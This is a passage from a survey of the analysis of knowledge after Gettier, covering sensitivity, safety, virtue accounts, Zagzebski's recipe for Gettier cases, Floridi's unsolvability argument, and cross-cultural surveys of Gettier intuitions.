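Nozick revised his conditions because of a counterexample he found himself. A grandmother sees her grandson and so believes he is well. If he were not well, his parents would hide it from her and she would still believe that he was. Her belief fails condition 3, but she knows he is well because she can see that he is. Nozick therefore tied the conditions to the method of forming the belief, so that condition 3 requires that, if p were false, S would not believe p *by the method S actually used*. The grandmother meets this condition because, if her grandson were ill and she looked at him, she would not come to believe that he was well.

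The amended analysis still implies that knowledge is not closed under deduction, which is its most disputed consequence. A woman sitting in a coffee shop believes that she is in a coffee shop. If she weren't, she would be at the office or the grocery store and would not think she was in a coffee shop, so this belief is sensitive. She also believes that she is not at home in bed having a lifelike dream of being in a coffee shop. If she were, she would still believe that she wasn't, so this belief is not sensitive. On Nozick's analysis, she knows that she is in a coffee shop and knows that this entails that she is not in bed dreaming of one, but she cannot come to know that she is not in bed dreaming by deducing it.

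Nozick took this to be a discovery. It let him concede to the sceptic that nobody knows they are not the victim of some perfect deception, while still denying that ordinary knowledge is lost as a result. Keith DeRose objected in 1995 that the view commits its holder to "abominable" conjunctions, such as that George knows he has hands but does not know that he isn't a handless victim of a demon.

Closure also fails in ordinary cases, so the failure is hard to dismiss as an oddity of claims about demons. Comesaña notes that on Nozick's definition one can know a conjunction without knowing one of its halves. An example is "I am in a coffee shop and I am not at home in bed dreaming of one". If that were false, the woman would most likely be at the grocery store, and she would not believe it. So she can know the whole conjunction without knowing its second half.

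Saul Kripke's objection raises the same problem with barns. Suppose that all the façades in Henry's county are green and the real barns are red, and that Henry has no idea that colour matters. His belief that there is a red barn in front of him is sensitive, because if there had been no red barn, he would have seen at most a green façade and would not have formed the belief. But if there had been no barn at all, there might well have been a green façade, which he would have taken for a barn. On Nozick's account, Henry therefore knows that there is a red barn there but does not know that there is a barn. Nozick's diagnosis of scepticism does not help here, since nobody is radically deceiving Henry, and the two beliefs seem to fall short of knowledge for exactly the same reason.

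Sensitivity also excludes people who plainly know. In Jonathan Vogel's example, someone leaves a glass of iced water outside at noon in July in Tucson. A couple of hours later, indoors, he believes that the ice has melted. If it somehow hadn't, he would still believe that it had. Most epistemologists have abandoned sensitivity for these reasons. A few still defend it, though Comesaña calls Adams and Clarke's 2005 defence valiant but unsuccessful.

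### Safety

Ernest Sosa kept the idea of a link between belief and fact and turned the conditional round. Writing B for S's believing that p, and A □→ C for "if A were so, C would be so", the two conditions are

- sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B
- safety: B □→ p

In elementary logic, "if not-p then not-B" and "if B then p" are equivalent, but they are not equivalent as conditionals about what would have happened, as another of Sosa's examples illustrates. In Pritchard's retelling, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise and a few minutes later believes that it is in the basement. His belief is safe, because the chute works well and the belief could not easily have been false. It is not sensitive, because he would still have believed it if the bag had got stuck on the third floor. He nevertheless seems to know that the bag is in the basement.

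On David Lewis's standard theory of such conditionals, a conditional is true whenever both its halves are true, so the formula would make every true belief safe. Sosa intended the stronger condition that p is true in *all nearby worlds* in which S believes it. Safety therefore ignores error in remote worlds, whereas sensitivity depends on what S believes in the nearest world in which p is false, however remote that world is. The coffee-shop customer's belief that she is not in bed dreaming can thus be safe, provided that she was in no real danger of having such a dream, and the abominable conjunction does not arise.

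Both conditions are meant to imply that Lottie does not know her ticket has lost. Her belief is not sensitive, because she would have held it even if the ticket had won. Whether it is safe depends on how near the world in which the ticket wins is to the actual one. Pritchard argues that this world is very near, although very improbable, because hardly anything would have to change for her numbers to come up. A good deal would have to change for Ernie's bag to get stuck. If there were a snag in the chute on which the bag could easily have caught, Ernie's belief would no longer be safe, and we would also stop thinking that he knows.

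This works only if safety tolerates no error in the closest worlds. A weaker version requires truth in only the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds. Lottie's ticket loses in that many, so she would know that it will lose. In 2005 Peter Murphy found a problem for the stronger version, using a variant of Kripke's barn case in which all the façades are red and some of the real barns are blue. Mary looks at a blue barn. She could not easily have been wrong in thinking it a blue barn, since there are no blue fakes, but she could easily have been wrong in thinking something was a barn. Closure therefore fails again, even though safety was meant to improve on sensitivity by preserving it.

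Necessary truths cause a different difficulty. Pritchard's Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that generates answers at random, and it displays 156. His belief that 12 × 13 = 156 could not easily have been false, since it is true in every possible world, so it appears to be safe. Pritchard replies that safety concerns how a person forms beliefs, not only the one proposition. In nearby worlds Mathema presses the same keys, gets a different number and believes something false, so his actual belief is unsafe.

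That wider reading may also help with Mary, because in a nearby world she looks at a red façade and falsely believes that it is a red barn. But it requires deciding which other beliefs are similar enough to count. If the calculator were jammed so that it always showed 156, Mathema would press the same keys, see the same number and be right every time. His belief would count as unsafe only if we included what he would have believed about other sums. *Against global method safety* argues that this sort of condition is too restrictive, partly because some methods can produce only one belief, so a person who uses such a method may not know anything similar through it.

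Comesaña argued in 2005 that someone can know something even though his belief is unsafe. In his example, Andy is giving a Halloween party in a house that is hard to find, so he posts Judy at a crossroads to direct guests down the left road. Andy doesn't want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to another house, down the right road. One of the invited guests seriously considers coming disguised as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left road. Comesaña claims that the guest now knows where the party is, but if he had worn the disguise, as he easily might have, he would have formed the same belief from the same testimony and been wrong. Relativising safety to a method doesn't avoid the problem, because the guest's method is to believe Judy whether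 or not he wears the disguise.

Defenders of safety deny that the guest's belief is unsafe. Bogardus (2014), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, objects that Comesaña wrongly infers that the guest forms his belief unsafely from the fact that he was at risk shortly before forming it. McBride, in *Safety*, argues that once the guest has decided against the costume, he turns up without it in every close world, and Judy's directions are right in all of them. McBride grants that the belief would be unsafe if the guest had decided by tossing a coin, but then we are also less inclined to say that he knows.

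I is tempting to conclude that only risks still open when the belief is formed should count.

But Lottie's draw was over before she formed her belief, so under that rule her ticket could no longer easily have won. McBride's version avoids this problem by holding a settled decision fixed across the close worlds while letting a chance event vary, though the distinction seems ad hoc.

Bogardus then offered a counterexample of his own. In *Is Safety in Danger?*, Broncano-Berrocal replies that it only confirms the need to relativise safety to methods, and *Saving safety from counterexamples* defends such a version of safety. Both defences need a rule for telling one method from another. Broncano-Berrocal finds that under several candidate rules safety cannot explain much-discussed cases, and he proposes a new rule.

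Other cases suggest that safety is not enough for knowledge. In 2007, Avram Hiller and Ram Neta changed the second half of Smith's either-or belief. Smith now infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown, unknown to Smith, has no musical talent. The belief is therefore true in every nearby world, which makes it safe, but Smith is still right by luck, as he was in the original case.

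Pritchard once held that safety was the only condition needed, but he came to think a different case decisive against that view. Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Whenever he looks at it, a hidden helper uses the thermostat to make the room match the reading. Temp cannot go wrong, so no condition about nearby error will exclude him. Yet he does not know the temperature, because the helper is adjusting the room to match his beliefs when it should be the other way round.

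### Apt belief

Virtue accounts begin from the person's ability. In 2007 Sosa compared believing to archery. A shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if the archer shoots with skill, and *apt* if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. Suppose a gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course, and a second gust happens to blow it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it is not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit.

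Sosa proposes that knowledge is apt belief. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence to get at the truth, and apt if it is true because of that competence. An archer's shot can likewise be accurate and adroit without being apt, if one gust blows the arrow off course and a second blows it back. In Gettier's second case, the misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford corresponds to the first gust and Brown's being in Barcelona to the second, so Smith's belief is not apt. Temp's belief about the temperature of his room is not apt either, because a hidden helper makes it true by adjusting the temperature to match his broken thermometer.

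By this time Sosa had given up safety as a requirement. In his own counterexample, a joker controls a surface and the lighting. He shows someone a red surface in white light, but might as easily have shown them a white surface in red light, which looks the same. Sosa thinks it plausible that the observer knows the surface is red, since they reached a true belief through good eyesight in good light.

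Sosa defines a competence as a disposition that would not easily produce false beliefs in conditions *normal* for its use. Comesaña points out that Sosa seems willing to grant that no one can specify these conditions without mentioning knowledge. If that is right, aptness may still help us understand knowledge, but it is no longer part of an analysis of knowledge in other terms.

The fake barn case is awkward for virtue theorists. Henry correctly identifies a real barn by using his eyesight, so his belief looks apt. Sosa accepts that Henry knows, and explains the contrary verdict by saying that he lacks a further, reflective kind of knowledge. Other virtue theorists reply that Henry has no ability to recognise barns in that county. Pritchard answers with the example of a pianist playing in a dry room surrounded by water, where the walls could give way at any moment. She couldn't play underwater,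 but while the room stays dry she is exercising the ability she always has. Likewise, Henry is looking at a real barn and exercising his usual ability to recognise one, despite the façades nearby.

Jennifer Lackey raised an objection from testimony, which Pritchard illustrates with a traveller called Jenny. Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. That person knows the area and tells her the way. Most philosophers would say that Jenny now knows the way, and much of what anyone knows comes from others like this. But she is right mainly because of her informant's competence. If knowing requires being right because of one's own ability, she seems not to know.

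The best reply is that Jenny does more than she appears to. She would not have asked an obvious tourist, and she would not have believed absurd directions or ones from a shifty or hostile stranger. Pritchard agrees, but thinks her ability is still only part of the explanation for her true belief. A virtue theorist who counts a partial contribution as enough can say that Jenny knows, but it then becomes even harder to deny that Henry knows, since his true belief is due almost entirely to his own eyesight.

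### Pritchard's two conditions

Pritchard concluded that excluding luck and requiring ability are separate demands, and that no version of one will take care of the other. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, dates the change in his view to 2007. On the combined analysis, S knows that p if and only if

1. S truly believes that p,
2. the belief is safe, and
3. it is the product of S's relevant cognitive abilities, so that S deserves a significant share of the credit for the safe success.

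The third condition is deliberately weaker than Sosa's. The ability has to contribute, but it need not be the main explanation of why the belief is true. This is how Pritchard sorts the cases:

| Case | Usual verdict | Safe? | True mainly because of ability? | Partly a product of ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford or Barcelona | Does not know | No | No | Yes |
| Lottery ticket, from the odds | Does not know | No | Apparently yes | Yes |
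| Rubbish chute | Knows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real barn among façades | Does not know | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermometer with hidden helper | Does not know | Yes | No | No |
| Directions from a stranger | Knows | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither safety nor the strong ability condition matches the usual verdict in every row. Safety together with the weak ability condition does.

One drawback is that the analysis no longer gives a single account of why someone fails to know, which raises the question of why one concept should contain two unrelated demands. Pritchard's answer draws on Edward Craig's suggestion that people need a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. A "reliable" informant may be someone with a reliable ability or someone it is safe to rely on. An informant can be reliable in one sense but not the other. For example, someone with excellent eyesight is no use for finding barns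 in Henry's county.

It is also not obvious that the weak ability condition can count Jenny as having knowledge while excluding Temp. Temp has working eyes, reads the dial correctly and has no reason to distrust it, which is arguably as much as Jenny contributes. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that the condition does not ensure that beliefs fit the facts rather than the reverse, which was Pritchard's reason for introducing it. The problem with arithmetic may remain too. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) contends that Pritchard's reading of safety does not solve it and that adding an ability condition does not help.

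Hiller and Neta's case challenges both conditions at once. Smith's belief about the Ford and the Grammy is safe, and it is as much a product of his abilities as his belief about the Ford and Barcelona, which Pritchard excluded only because it was unsafe. Pritchard could appeal to his wider reading of safety, since Smith also believes on the same evidence that Jones owns a Ford, which is false. But Bill, who mistook an ultramarine dress for indigo, still knew that it wasn't scarlet. He also formed a false belief on the same evidence, so a reading of safety wide enough to exclude Smith seems to exclude him as well.

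## Zagzebski's argument that Gettier cases cannot be escaped

By the early 1990s, philosophers had refuted dozens of definitions of knowledge, usually with a new counterexample for each. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, Zagzebski (1994) argued that these failures have a common source. She gave a recipe for producing a Gettier case against almost any definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else, including definitions that nobody had proposed yet.

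### The recipe

Let X be whatever an analysis adds to true belief. It could be justification, a reliable process or a long clause about defeaters. The argument runs:

1. X is closely connected with truth but does not guarantee it. So some possible belief has X, to the degree that knowledge requires, and is false.
2. That belief is false through bad luck.
3. There is another possible case in which the belief has X exactly as before, but a separate piece of good luck makes it true.
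4. In that case, the person does not know.
5. So a true belief with X is not always knowledge, and the analysis fails.

In symbols, with ◇ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily", Zagzebski moves from ◇(B ∧ X ∧ ¬T) to ◇(B ∧ X ∧ T ∧ ¬K). If the move is always legitimate, an analysis of this form can be correct only if □((B ∧ X) → T), meaning that no false belief could have X.

Smith, the man in Gettier's cases, deduces a true belief from a false one, so Gettier has to assume closure, the principle that justification carries over from a belief to what is deduced from it. Zagzebski keeps the same belief throughout and changes the facts around it, so rejecting closure does not answer her argument.

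Zagzebski blames bad luck in step 2 because if some describable feature of the situation explained the error, one could add its absence to X, and X would then guarantee truth. This argument has a small gap, since whoever proposed X may have overlooked the feature. The gap matters little, because an X that overlooks a systematic source of error is flawed anyway.

### From Mary's husband to Ernie's rubbish

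One of Zagzebski's targets was Alvin Plantinga, who had recently claimed that Gettier problems arise only for internalist theories. On his theory, a belief has warrant when properly working faculties produce it in an environment that suits them, according to a design plan successfully aimed at truth. The faculties need not be perfect.

Mary has good eyesight and has often recognised her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in rather dim light. Tonight the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who looks a lot like him. She has strong reason to believe that the brother is in Australia. She is no hastier than usual, and nobody is trying to fool her. She believes that her husband is in the living room, and she is wrong. If her husband were also in the room, on the other side where she couldn't see him, her belief would be true. Her faculties would be working exactly as well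 as before, but she would not know that he was there.

If Plantinga denied that Mary's belief has enough warrant for knowledge, he would also have to deny that she knows on the evenings when she is right, because she forms her belief in the same way then. Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit (2003) say in *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* that he later added a condition, which they call an "epicycle", to guarantee that no false belief has enough warrant for knowledge.

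Zagzebski's other new case is about defeaters. Dr Jones diagnoses a patient with a certain virus because he has all its symptoms and very high levels of antibodies to it. No other known virus fits, all her evidence is true, and nothing accessible to her counts significantly against the diagnosis. But the symptoms come from a second, undiscovered virus, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, so her diagnosis is wrong. Now suppose the patient has also just caught the first virus, too recently for it to affect his symptoms or antibodies. The diagnosis is now right, but Dr Jones doesn't know this. She has not reasoned from any falsehood, so Clark's ban on false lemmas does not exclude her belief either.

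Whether the doctor's justification is undefeated depends on which undermining truths the analysis allows. If it allows none, no false belief can have undefeated justification, because the fact that the belief is false undermines any evidence for it. Zagzebski grants that her recipe does not work against such an analysis. If an analysis allows some, a false diagnosis can have undefeated justification, and Zagzebski can then change the case so that the diagnosis is true by accident.

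The recipe fits the barn case less neatly. Zagzebski says the driver has bad luck because his normally reliable eyesight is unreliable in this region, where there are three façades for every real barn, and good luck because he is looking at a real one. But a reliabilist who measures reliability region by region can reply that the driver's belief never had X.

The recipe also works on a condition that entered the debate after 1994, the weaker version of safety. On this definition, knowledge is justified true belief that is true in the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds in which the person holds it. Ernie drops his rubbish down the chute and believes that it is in the basement. This time a neighbour on the third floor happens to be poking a broom through the hatch, and the bag catches on it. Ernie's belief is false, but it is true in nearly all nearby worlds, since hardly any of them have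 a broom in the chute at the wrong moment. If the neighbour, on his way out, then carries the bag down to the basement before Ernie forms his belief, the belief is true and just as safe. But the chute, which is Ernie's whole reason for the belief, did not get the bag there, so he seems no better placed to know where it is than Dr Jones was to know her diagnosis.

If safety requires truth in *every* nearby world, the recipe's first step fails, because Ernie's belief is false in the actual world, which is as near as any.

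### Conditions that no false belief can meet

Many of the analyses that replaced justification also rule out the false belief that the recipe starts from. A fact that doesn't obtain cannot cause a belief, so Goldman's causal condition entails truth. Nozick's sensitivity condition does too, because a person who believes p, and would not believe it if it were false, must be right. Sosa's apt beliefs are true by definition. Howard-Snyder and colleagues quote several philosophers, including Goldman and Nozick, who adopted conditions of this kind with Gettier's cases in mind.

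These analyses still have counterexamples. Turri describes a version of the sheep story in which the disguised dog appears to the observer only when there is a real sheep nearby, and keeps him away from anything else he might mistake for a sheep. The observer's belief that there is a sheep nearby is reliably formed, sensitive and safe. But Turri thinks it would be very surprising if the observer had knowledge in this case and not in the original one. The dog ensures that the belief is true, so its truth doesn't depend on a second accident.

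So even if Zagzebski is right that X must entail truth, one that does may still not be enough for knowledge. For example, X could be "justified and true". No false belief can have that property, but Gettier's original cases still refute the analysis.

### Can the truth change while X stays fixed?

The most disputed step in the argument is the one from a false belief to an accidentally true one. It fails for necessary falsehoods, since no accident could make it true that two plus five equals ten. An analysis would therefore escape the argument if the only false beliefs it allowed to have X were necessarily false, but such an analysis would be strange. Merricks (1995), in *Warrant Entails Truth*, asks what reasonable account would allow warrant for a false belief about arithmetic but never for a plausible mistake about whether there is a dog nearby.

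A more serious exception is an X that depends on how the belief comes to be true. Sharon Ryan proposed such an account of warrant in 1996. Merricks (1997), in *More On Warrant's Entailing Truth*, interprets it as the view that a belief is warranted if and only if it is justified and either false or non-accidentally true. False beliefs can have warrant on this account, but accidentally true ones cannot, so Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases fails. But each belief's warrant then depends, in a peculiar way, on its truth. Mary's belief has warrant while her husband is out and loses it when he slips into the room behind her, making the belief accidentally true. Merricks objects that a belief cannot become warranted just by becoming false.

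Howard-Snyder and colleagues have a better version, on which S's belief that p is warranted only if it would not be accidentally true *if it were true*. In their example, a zookeeper has accidentally poisoned the zoo's only zebra and has painted a mule to replace it. Visitors see the mule and believe that there is a zebra in front of them. In the nearest worlds in which they are right, the keeper didn't poison the zebra or found another one, and they see it in the normal way, so their false belief meets the condition. If we try to complete Zagzebski's recipe by hiding a real zebra behind the mule, the belief becomes accidentally true and no longer meets the condition for warrant.

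In *What is Knowledge?*, Zagzebski accepts that this proposal, which she heard at a conference in 1996, avoids Gettier cases without entailing truth. She also concedes that her recipe assumes that a belief with X could always have been accidentally true. But she objects that the condition is vague, negative, ad hoc and of little theoretical or practical use. Howard-Snyder and colleagues answer that she has mistaken it for a definition, when it is only a constraint that every theory of warrant should satisfy. They agree that it is not sufficient. For example, someone's belief that all of their own beliefs are non-accidentally true meets the condition, because in any world where that belief is true, it is itself non-accidentally true. But they are surely not warranted in holding it.

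This answer is fair, but it doesn't explain "accidentally", and its condition can be hard to apply. Whether Mary's mistaken belief meets the condition depends on which would be the smaller change, putting her husband in his chair or putting him elsewhere in the room.

Merricks had tried to show that no exception is possible, at least when X is warrant itself, whatever warrant turns out to be. Suppose that in world W someone has a warranted but false belief that Jones owns a Ford Escort. World W* is the same, except that seconds before the belief was formed, Jones's aunt died thousands of miles away and left him an Escort. In W* the belief is true, but only by accident, so it is not knowledge. It therefore isn't warranted, since a warranted true belief is knowledge by definition. Merricks found it incredible that an unknown woman's death could remove the warrant, so he concluded that the belief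 was not warranted in W either, and that no false belief is warranted.

In 1995, Merricks assumed that whether a belief has warrant depends only on the reasons for it and its causes. Howard-Snyder and colleagues objected that the barn façades affect the driver's warrant without being among his reasons or the causes of his belief. In 1997, Merricks allowed warrant to depend on anything in the person's "overall epistemic situation", including the surroundings and any defeaters. He added that if a belief has warrant in one world and lacks it in another, something in that situation must be *better* in the first world. He argued that nothing about W is better than W*, and that one can even suppose the aunt dies and bequeaths the car in both worlds, a few seconds later in W.

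Howard-Snyder and colleagues use that last detail against Merricks. If W contains a dying aunt whose will leaves Jones an Escort, it contains an accident waiting to happen. The belief would then be only accidentally true if it were true, so it has no warrant. If W contains no such aunt, the worlds differ in a relevant way after all. Merricks's argument requires an accident waiting to happen behind every false belief that might be warranted, and they see no reason to expect one.

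Their position has the odd consequence that a stranger's will can determine whether a false belief about Jones's car is warranted. But anyone who denies that the driver knows he is looking at a barn already accepts that facts he has never come across can affect whether he knows. The dispute remains open. Howard-Snyder and colleagues say they are not arguing that warranted false beliefs exist. In *Warrant without truth?*, Coffman argues that the key premise of the best argument for Merricks's conclusion conflicts with something extremely plausible about warrant. He also constructs and assesses a new argument that false beliefs can have warrant.

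Zagzebski does not need a general answer to attack a particular analysis. If X concerns only Mary's faculties and the parts of her surroundings that affect what she sees, one can check that her husband's arrival behind her does not affect X. The exceptions are conditions that mention accident or something that serves the same purpose.

### Does the verdict always follow?

The recipe guarantees a case that meets the analysis, but someone still has to judge that the person in it lacks knowledge. Zagzebski judges so because the belief might just as well have been false. Merricks relies on the principle that an accidentally true belief is not knowledge. He counts a belief as accidentally true if its truth has no "relevant connection" to the reasons for it or the processes behind it, but he admits that he has no analysis of relevance. That doesn't matter much for Dr Jones, but it does for the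 driver, because the barn he sees causes his belief in the usual way.

Some second accidents also repair the connection that the first one broke. Suppose Ernie's neighbour is the building's caretaker, whose job includes clearing the chute and taking stuck bags to the basement. It would then be reasonable to say that Ernie knows where his rubbish is, because the building's arrangements for rubbish have worked. The recipe therefore has to be applied carefully, but it still works, because one belief that satisfies an analysis without being knowledge is enough to refute it.

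The verdict fails in more cases if X is only weakly connected to truth. Perhaps Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel were all justified in their metaphysical theories, although most of those theories must be false. Zagzebski says that if one of these philosophers happened to be right, some theorists might be willing to call his belief knowledge. On this view, knowledge already involves so much luck that a little more doesn't rule it out, so Gettier's Smith has knowledge too. She expects few philosophers to want this view.

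Zagzebski therefore shows that an analysis of knowledge as true belief plus X is wrong if three conditions hold: a false belief could have X, at least one such belief could have been true by luck without losing X, and the person would then not know. JTB, simple reliabilism, Plantinga's original theory and the weaker version of safety all meet these conditions, and explaining "justified" or "reliable" differently will not save them as long as a false belief could still have X. She does not show that knowledge has no analysis, because her argument does not apply if X entails truth or if a belief would lose X when it was true by luck.

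### What the ways out cost

If X is a person's evidence, requiring it to entail the truth of the belief means giving up fallibilism. This leads to scepticism, as it did for defenders of JTB: Dr Jones, for example, could never know a diagnosis. In 1994 Zagzebski could name only one philosopher, Robert Almeder, who thought that being justified in believing p entails p.

But X does not have to be evidence, or anything else a person can check by reflection. Seeing a sheep entails that there is a sheep, and people see sheep all the time. On such an externalist account, warrant entails truth and ordinary people still know a great deal. The drawback is that warrant becomes partly a matter of luck. Mary may look with equal care on Monday, when her husband is in the chair, and on Tuesday, when his brother is, but her belief has warrant only on Monday. The separate truth condition also becomes redundant.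 That would matter little if anyone could specify the link to truth without running into cases like Turri's dog.

An easier way to avoid Gettier cases is to add a clause that excludes luck by name. "Justified true belief that is not a Gettier case" has no Gettier cases, but it is uninformative. "Non-accidentally true belief" is a little better. Zagzebski objects that philosophers took non-accidentality from famous cases in which knowledge is missing, not from clear cases of knowledge, so it only rules out one kind of connection between belief and truth. It may also be too weak. Turri imagines a guardian angel who makes everything a person wishes for come true. That person's wishful beliefs are not true by accident, but many philosophers think it absurd to call them knowledge.

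Zagzebski wanted a positive account of knowledge, which she modeled on ethics. In her example, a just and careful judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man. Then somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, and the judge sentences the right person. The judge has good motives, acts as a just person would and gets the right result, but does not deserve the praise due to someone who found the killer. To deserve that praise, the judge would have to get the right result *because of* those motives and that conduct.

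Zagzebski defines knowledge as "belief arising out of acts of intellectual virtue". An act of this kind comes from a virtuous motive, such as open-mindedness, is what people with that virtue characteristically do in the circumstances, and reaches the truth because of these features. A belief that arises this way therefore cannot be false. Dr Jones believes what she does because she is a conscientious doctor, but that is not why her belief is true, so by this definition she does not have knowledge.

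The definition depends mainly on the phrase "because of", as does Sosa's account of apt belief, and Zagzebski says that she knows of no adequate analysis of the phrase. Asking whether the person would have been right in similar circumstances is, in her view, only a rough test. She also reports Peter Klein's worry that the definition is circular, since a person may need to know what a virtuous person would know about the situation in order to act as a virtuous person would. The definition avoids her own recipe, but it is hard to use it to settle a disputed case until someone explains "because of" without relying on verdicts about who knows.

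### Floridi's claim of logical unsolvability

Floridi (2004), in *On the Logical Unsolvability of the Gettier Problem*, went further and claimed to prove that nobody can repair JTB, whether by strengthening its justification condition or by adding new conditions. He treats truth and justification as separate resources that have to work together to produce knowledge. In his example, a dentist correctly suspects that a patient has early decay in two teeth and asks a radiologist for an image. The first image she receives belongs to another patient with the same name and the same condition. The second shows the decay in the wrong jaw. The third is of the right teeth but doesn't show the decay, although tartar and noise in the data make it seem to. If the dentist relied on any of these images, she would have a justified true belief but be right by luck.

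Floridi argues that the Gettier problem is the "coordinated attack" problem from computer science. Two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messages, which may get lost, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. The first general proposes a time. The second receives the message but cannot count on the first to attack, because the first doesn't know that it arrived. The second therefore sends a confirmation, but doesn't know whether that arrived. However many messages get through, the sender of the last one cannot be sure that it arrived, and it is a theorem that no system of messages can guarantee a joint attack. In Floridi's version, truth and justification are the generals and fallibilism is the unreliable messenger, so nothing can guarantee that truth and justification coordinate.

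The theorem is sound, but the comparison is weak. The generals fail because each refuses to attack until he is sure the other will, whereas truth and justification are not agents that need confirmation before acting. A fallibilist holds that knowledge requires the connection between them to be in place, not that anything guarantees it in advance. When the dentist receives an image that clearly shows the decay in the right teeth, the connection is in place, even though it could have failed. An analysis has to describe what that success consists in, and the theorem does not rule out such a description. Floridi's argument also risks proving too much, because if knowledge needs coordination that fallible methods can never achieve, then nobody knows anything by fallible methods, however one defines knowledge.

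Floridi anticipates the suggestion of adding the clause "and the truth and the justification are successfully coordinated", and replies that this begs the question, because it amounts to saying that the case is not a Gettier case. The criticism is fair, but it repeats Zagzebski's criticism of "no luck" clauses. It shows that this clause is uninformative, which falls well short of proving that no informative clause exists. Floridi limits his result to accounts that keep JTB's framework, and compares it to the proof that nobody can square the circle with straightedge and compass.

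*Epistemic Fallibilism* reaches a similar conclusion without using the example of the generals. It argues that even the strongest inductive justification does not guarantee truth, so every attempt must fail to separate the cases where it properly indicates truth from those where it does not. This argument is convincing against repairs that consider only how good the justification is, since Dr Jones's evidence is just as good when she is wrong. But an analysis can also mention facts that Dr Jones cannot check, such as which virus is causing the symptoms.

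## Do people agree on the verdicts about Gettier cases?

Gettier's cases, and those made by Zagzebski's recipe, refute an analysis only if the usual verdict, that the person lacks knowledge, is right. Philosophers who devised such cases generally said this verdict was obvious and expected readers to agree. Most of those readers were other epistemologists, and until 2001 hardly anyone checked whether people outside the profession give the same verdict.

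Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical questions with surveys and experiments, have since asked thousands of people about Gettier cases. Americans and Indians might judge the same case differently, people everywhere might judge one case differently from another, or answers might change with the wording of the question. These would be different problems, so it helps to keep the results separate.

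### Differences between groups

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave a short story to undergraduates at Rutgers University (*Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, 2001). Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He is not aware that someone has stolen the Buick and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

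Of the 66 students classed as Western, 49 (74%) chose "only believes", the usual verdict among philosophers. Only 10 of the 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of the 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent (39%) did. Weinberg and colleagues had predicted the East Asian result because psychologists had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by overall similarity and Westerners by causes, and a Gettier case is very similar to an ordinary case of knowledge except in what makes the belief true. They had no explanation like this for the other group. They concluded that epistemologists who appeal to "our" intuitions may be studying only their own culture.

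Groups of 23 are small, and the story has a flaw. A reader could reasonably suppose that someone who has driven a Buick for years would replace it with another American car. Bob's evidence would then support his belief even though the car is now a Pontiac, and he would no longer be right by luck. Sosa later made the more general point that readers fill in details a story leaves out, and if people from different backgrounds fill them in differently, they are not disagreeing about the same case.

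Kim and Yuan repeated the 2001 study in 2015 with the same car story and found no evidence of a cultural difference. FORRT's atlas of replications records this as a failed replication on its page about the 2001 paper, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*. Turri had already presented one of the original stories in stages to 27 Indians, and 85% denied that the character knew, though that sample was also tiny.

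Stich, who co-wrote the original paper, later helped to run larger studies. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. It used two Gettier cases. In one, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work. He phones the University Hospital, which confirms that it has admitted a Mary Jones, so he believes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital, so his belief is true. In the other case, Luke believes that someone in his office has been to Las Vegas, because his colleague Victor has shown him skilfully faked photos of a trip there. Victor stayed at home, but another colleague secretly went to Las Vegas, so Luke's belief is also true.

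Each story came with two questions about knowledge. The plain one was whether the character knows, yes or no. The longer one offered a choice between "knows" and "feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". On the longer question, between 65% and 95% of people in every country denied knowledge in each Gettier case, and the countries did not differ significantly. These figures come from 245 of the 521 people, because Machery and colleagues left out anyone who thought a character's belief was unjustified or who failed other checks. Leaving out people who doubted the justification makes sense, since a case counts against JTB only if the belief is justified. Putting them back raised the sample to 409, and the pattern was much the same.

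*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, by Machery, Stich and colleagues, reports how 2,230 people at 24 sites in 23 countries, speaking 17 languages, responded to Paul's story. On the longer question, most people at 23 of the sites said that Paul did not know his wife was in hospital, usually by a majority of 70% to 90%. Three quarters of a sample of the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, gave this answer. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few to show much.

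The best evidence suggests that cultures share the usual verdict on at least one Gettier case. This fits the history of philosophy, since Jennifer Nagel's *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, a reply to Stich, mentions Dharmottara among the Eastern philosophers who used reactions to particular cases to study knowledge.

The 24-site study also compared people within cultures. Men and women gave the same answers, although some earlier work had suggested otherwise. More conscientious people were less likely to deny that Paul knew. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied it, the model would predict that about 60% of the most conscientious would. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, or a reason to trust one group's verdict more than the other's.

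People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions with tempting wrong answers, agreed with philosophers more often. People who got all three right had about twice the odds of denying knowledge on the plain question as those who got none right, and nearly three times the odds on the longer one. This suggests that careful thought makes the usual verdict more likely, although earlier studies of other cases found no effect of reflection.

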